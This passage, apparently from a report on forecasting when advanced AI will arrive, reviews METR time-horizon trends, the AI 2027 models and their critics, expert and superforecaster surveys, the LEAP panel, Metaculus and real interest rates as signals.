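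The second choice, the horizon AI must reach, depends even more on the forecaster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when an *Automated Coder* will exist, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon required from three years to one because a new model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists this among the reasons he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The shorter horizon by itself removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent rate.

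### AI 2027 and the infinite horizon

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. One of the models behind it started from METR's horizon and calculated when the trend would reach the level needed for a superhuman coder. It also allowed for *superexponential* growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

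Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the projected horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

This sum doesn't depend on the starting point, so an AI that begins with a one-minute horizon and one that begins with an eight-hour horizon both reach an infinite horizon in month 45. With ordinary exponential growth, the second would stay 40 months ahead of the first. The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), arguing that the curve's shape largely determined the forecast and that neither theory nor METR's data justified that shape.

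Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but kept the possibility of superexponential growth. One argument for such growth is that someone who can do a one-month project probably needs few new skills to do a two-month one, so later doublings may be easier. Another is that if AI will one day outperform people on tasks of any length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, and ordinary exponential growth can't make it infinite.

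The second argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the curve bends, and a forecast for the next few years depends on that. The data don't show it either. METR found that an exponential fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date, but *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements are compatible with several kinds of growth. By August 2026 the forecasters themselves had written that their use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth, that this disagreement can lead to vastly different dates, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

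### The revised model

The group's newer AI Futures Model therefore has two alternatives to time horizons. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the projected date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

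A target of 20 is easier to defend than a horizon of one year or three, but the starting value is hard to estimate. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. A METR study had measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a compromise between these and other estimates.

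All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their overall forecasts in August were still far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

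These three people built the model together and had the same data, so their differences come from judgment.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also scored the original scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, finding that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, a preliminary update had raised that figure to 75%. In November, the forecasters moved their forecasts sharply earlier. All of them now expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

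The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

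They responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This is a weak basis for a date, because a model that gave such a low probability to the present may well be wrong about the future, and the group couldn't determine why the model had failed. Simpler extrapolations that don't use the simulations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

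METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The evidence is also hard to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's largest revision of the year therefore came from an expert judgment about confidential data, and METR then fed that judgment into a model.

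### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR gives this difference as a reason an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over every job. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has tried to measure the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI.

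In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He also estimated that the best models from any company had a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 (a separate calculation from METR's 27). This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes.

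Part of the gap could come from whose time is measured. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons are based on outsiders' times. If the companies used their own employees' times, familiarity with the work could explain much of a 33-fold gap, but not much of a 133-fold gap.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasting than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay a given horizon on real work by about 18 months at the recent rate. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, when models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on cleaner ones. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections imply. If that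 continues, no fixed delay will correct the forecast. The evidence covers only four months at one company, but it comes from real tasks, while METR's messier tasks were still test problems.

Naam also answers three objections: that the index is a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The second is hard to test because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for that. The third could matter a great deal at 80% success, because if a quarter of the tasks of every length were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon.

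### Uneven units and uncertain times

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects to the chart's vertical axis. One more degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI ability has equal units like this. In early 2026 the best horizon rose from about five hours with Opus 4.5 to about twelve with Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if hours of horizon were equal units of ability, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. He thinks the trend is probably exponential because the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in a model's score look like explosive growth in its horizon.

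This is a good objection to statements such as "AI is twice as capable as it was four months ago". It applies less to forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon, because stretching the axis moves the curve and the target together, so the date doesn't change. But it also undermines one argument for the recent trend. Epoch AI's index also sped up in 2024, which people have treated as confirmation of METR's result. Lewis suggests that the way researchers built both measures could have produced the same apparent acceleration.

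The human times are another weak point. METR (2026) acknowledged that, in the version of the test it introduced in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

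An error of 2.3 times moves a projected date by only about four months at the recent rate. The projection could be further off if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The 80% horizons are the least reliable. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so METR doesn't estimate the 80% point independently of the 50% one. According to METR (2026), other reasonable curves would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizons by up to 35%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons should instead be about ten times shorter, to allow for tasks of equal length varying in difficulty. Even that change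 delays the forecasts by only about a year.

### The sceptics and the mathematics

Other critics doubt that progress on tests like METR's will lead to general intelligence or to rapid change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, does not generalise reliably beyond its training data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations are slow to adopt even very capable tools. In November 2026, Kapoor welcomed METR's new judgment tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

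Gebru and Bender accused AI companies of hype in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is superintelligence near?", September 2026). They argued that experts who examined that summer's mathematical breakthroughs had found them less novel than they looked.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude had no earlier proof to imitate, so the result counts heavily against the idea that deep learning can only recombine what people have already worked out.

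A mathematical proof produced by AI is much weaker evidence about how well AI can do work that is harder to check, because reinforcement learning is most effective where a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones, and mathematics is the clearest case. A proof is also no evidence of how quickly companies will reorganise around AI, so it does little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

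People who have followed the same events now disagree about how far to generalise from mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, and he changed his mind in large part because mathematics had progressed so quickly. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

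## What experts and crowds predict, and how their predictions have scored

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the date had moved by only one year.

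### How the wording moves the date

In the same survey, respondents who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a date of 2116. The two dates were more than sixty years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know why. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. But the questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected to be among the last machines could take over. Thinking about the hardest job first may well have led them to give a later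 date in their final answer.

A second gap is harder to explain away because it appeared between people who were asked about the same event. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers, so it depends partly on the decision to give each format to half the sample.

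Framing effects distort comparisons over time less, since the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same formats. Even the 34-year figure was lower than the 37 years that remained until 2060, the 2022 survey's combined date. The survey is therefore better evidence for a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than for any particular year.

Only 15% of the invited researchers took part. People with strong views about the future of AI might have been more likely to respond, so the organisers paid participants and revealed little about the topic beforehand. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most respondents gave dates for something they had not considered at length.

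Grace and colleagues accept that large framing effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the average answer. They still think the survey is worth using alongside other evidence, because researchers are familiar with the technology.

Events have already contradicted one of the survey's results. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, which put the mathematics in 2043 at the earliest. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three years after the survey.

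### The forecasting tournaments

Forecasts of AI test results can already be scored, unlike forecasts about AGI. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began a contest in which people predicted AI scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. Both AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, predicted scores that were far too low. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt found the MATH result in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

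The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was larger. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, who answered 172 questions. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of them. The table shows how likely each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

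| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts did better, though they too had thought all four results unlikely. Part of their advantage may come from expecting a lot from their own field, which helps when the field is moving fast, rather than from knowing more about AI. Specialists in climate technology also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions,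 experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

The tournament also compared forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

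This comparison covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI, so it can't show whether a trend line would have predicted the AI results better than people did. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI scores changed quickly, and a rule that predicted no change would have been wrong about all four results in the table.

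The scores also gave no guide to whose long-range views to trust, since participants who were accurate about the near future were no more or less worried about catastrophes by 2100 than the others. Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which will test views about AGI more directly. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

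### A year of forecasts from people who expected AI soon

A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, drew a very different crowd. It had 421 respondents, mostly junior AI professionals who followed the site, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

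| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

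These forecasts were much more accurate than those of the 2022 tournament, but they looked only one year ahead, and the forecasters had more recent trends to work from. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Epoch AI concluded from some respondents' explanations that they had neglected the existing trend and wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

Extending a trend would not have made the revenue forecast accurate. The starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, but actual revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even a group that expected very rapid AI progress badly underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

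Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than the rest, but their predictions were no more accurate. Checking the accuracy of more benchmark forecasts would not settle every disagreement about AGI. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in real work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

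### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. Its 339 experts include much-cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The different kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts, and most experts expected far slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

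In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

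The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who held all these median views would put the overall chance of AGI at 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). In 2023, AI researchers gave an earlier date, 2047, for HLMI, although HLMI is a harder target that includes physical work.

Superforecasters gave 2047 for the same conditional question, three years earlier than the experts. In the panel's first surveys, in 2025, they had expected slightly less progress than the experts. They had also changed their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 more than the experts had, so superforecasters, who did worst at forecasting AI in 2022, no longer seem more cautious than the experts.

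#### A forecast that was nearly out of date in three weeks

The panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

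The end of the year was about 8.4 months away when the survey opened. Growth from 1.5 hours at the two rates that METR has reported would give:

- doubling every 7 months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours
- doubling every 3.6 months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/3.6) ≈ 7.6 hours

The experts' median matches the slower rate, but they may not have calculated it that way, since a median can combine many lines of reasoning. They could also have used the faster rate, since analysts had estimated tenfold yearly growth early in 2026. By November, METR's 50% horizon had reached 27 hours on its new tasks. If the 80% horizon was still a fifth of that, it was about 5.4 hours, already well above the panel's forecast with a month of the year left.

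The experts' longer forecast implies much slower growth. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the two medians work out to one doubling every 29 to 39 months after 2026. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2028.

#### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, so in substance the event happened in November 2026, fourteen years before the deadline.

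Murphy and colleagues print the question's full wording, which determines the formal answer. For a solution to count, the Clay Institute must credibly report that AI found it, or that people found it and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

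The Clay Institute responded to the proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). A computer has already checked the proof, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The forecasting question requires a reported solution, not a paid prize, so it could resolve sooner.

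A 60% forecast is a decent one for something that then happens. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. One sceptic argued from AI's results on FrontierMath that "a Millennium Problem seems well away", mistaking a test score for a limit on what AI could soon do. Another argued that such problems were far harder than most useful work and that companies had little reason to try them, but underestimated how much AI companies wanted to solve famous problems.

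#### What 23% meant

The panel's forecast of overall progress by the end of 2030 was more problematic. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. They first reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, in which AI can surpass the best human minds and workers.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no option for that view, and the choices might have nudged people towards predicting faster progress. Connacher Murphy, who helped write the report, replied that respondents were choosing the scenario that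 *best matched* their view, so the slow one also covered anything slower. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The slow scenario no longer looks ambitious about software. By November 2026 the best models succeeded half the time on METR tasks that take a person 27 hours, although test tasks are tidier than freelance work. Bouchard's point about survey design still holds, because nobody can tell how much the three options influenced the answers without repeating the survey with different ones.

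Bouchard's other objection was more serious. The organisers had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose volcanologists predict what share of their colleagues will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not should answer close to 100%, because if it happens, all the colleagues will know. We can therefore learn very little from the answer about how likely that person thinks an eruption is.

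By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that progress most resembles the rapid scenario. That figure can't be compared directly with a model's probability of AGI by 2030.

### Metaculus and the bond market

Between 2023 and 2025, the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from 2039 to 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. The expected wait shrank from 16 years to six, though the passage of time alone would have shortened it by only about two years. Most of the change therefore came from new evidence or from users rethinking the old evidence. Users who had weighed the early evidence well should not have needed such a large correction, unless progress in those two years was a real surprise.

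Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, could in principle be used to infer what investors expect from AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Expecting AI to kill everyone would also discourage saving. In a standard growth model the real rate is *r* = ρ + θ*g*, where ρ is impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. With θ equal to 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would add 28 percentage points to the rate. Low long-term rates would therefore suggest that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But investors could be wrong for a long time, because a trader who foresees the change may have to wait years for others to agree before profiting. The profit is also worth less to that trader if it arrives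 just before AI makes everyone rich or kills them.
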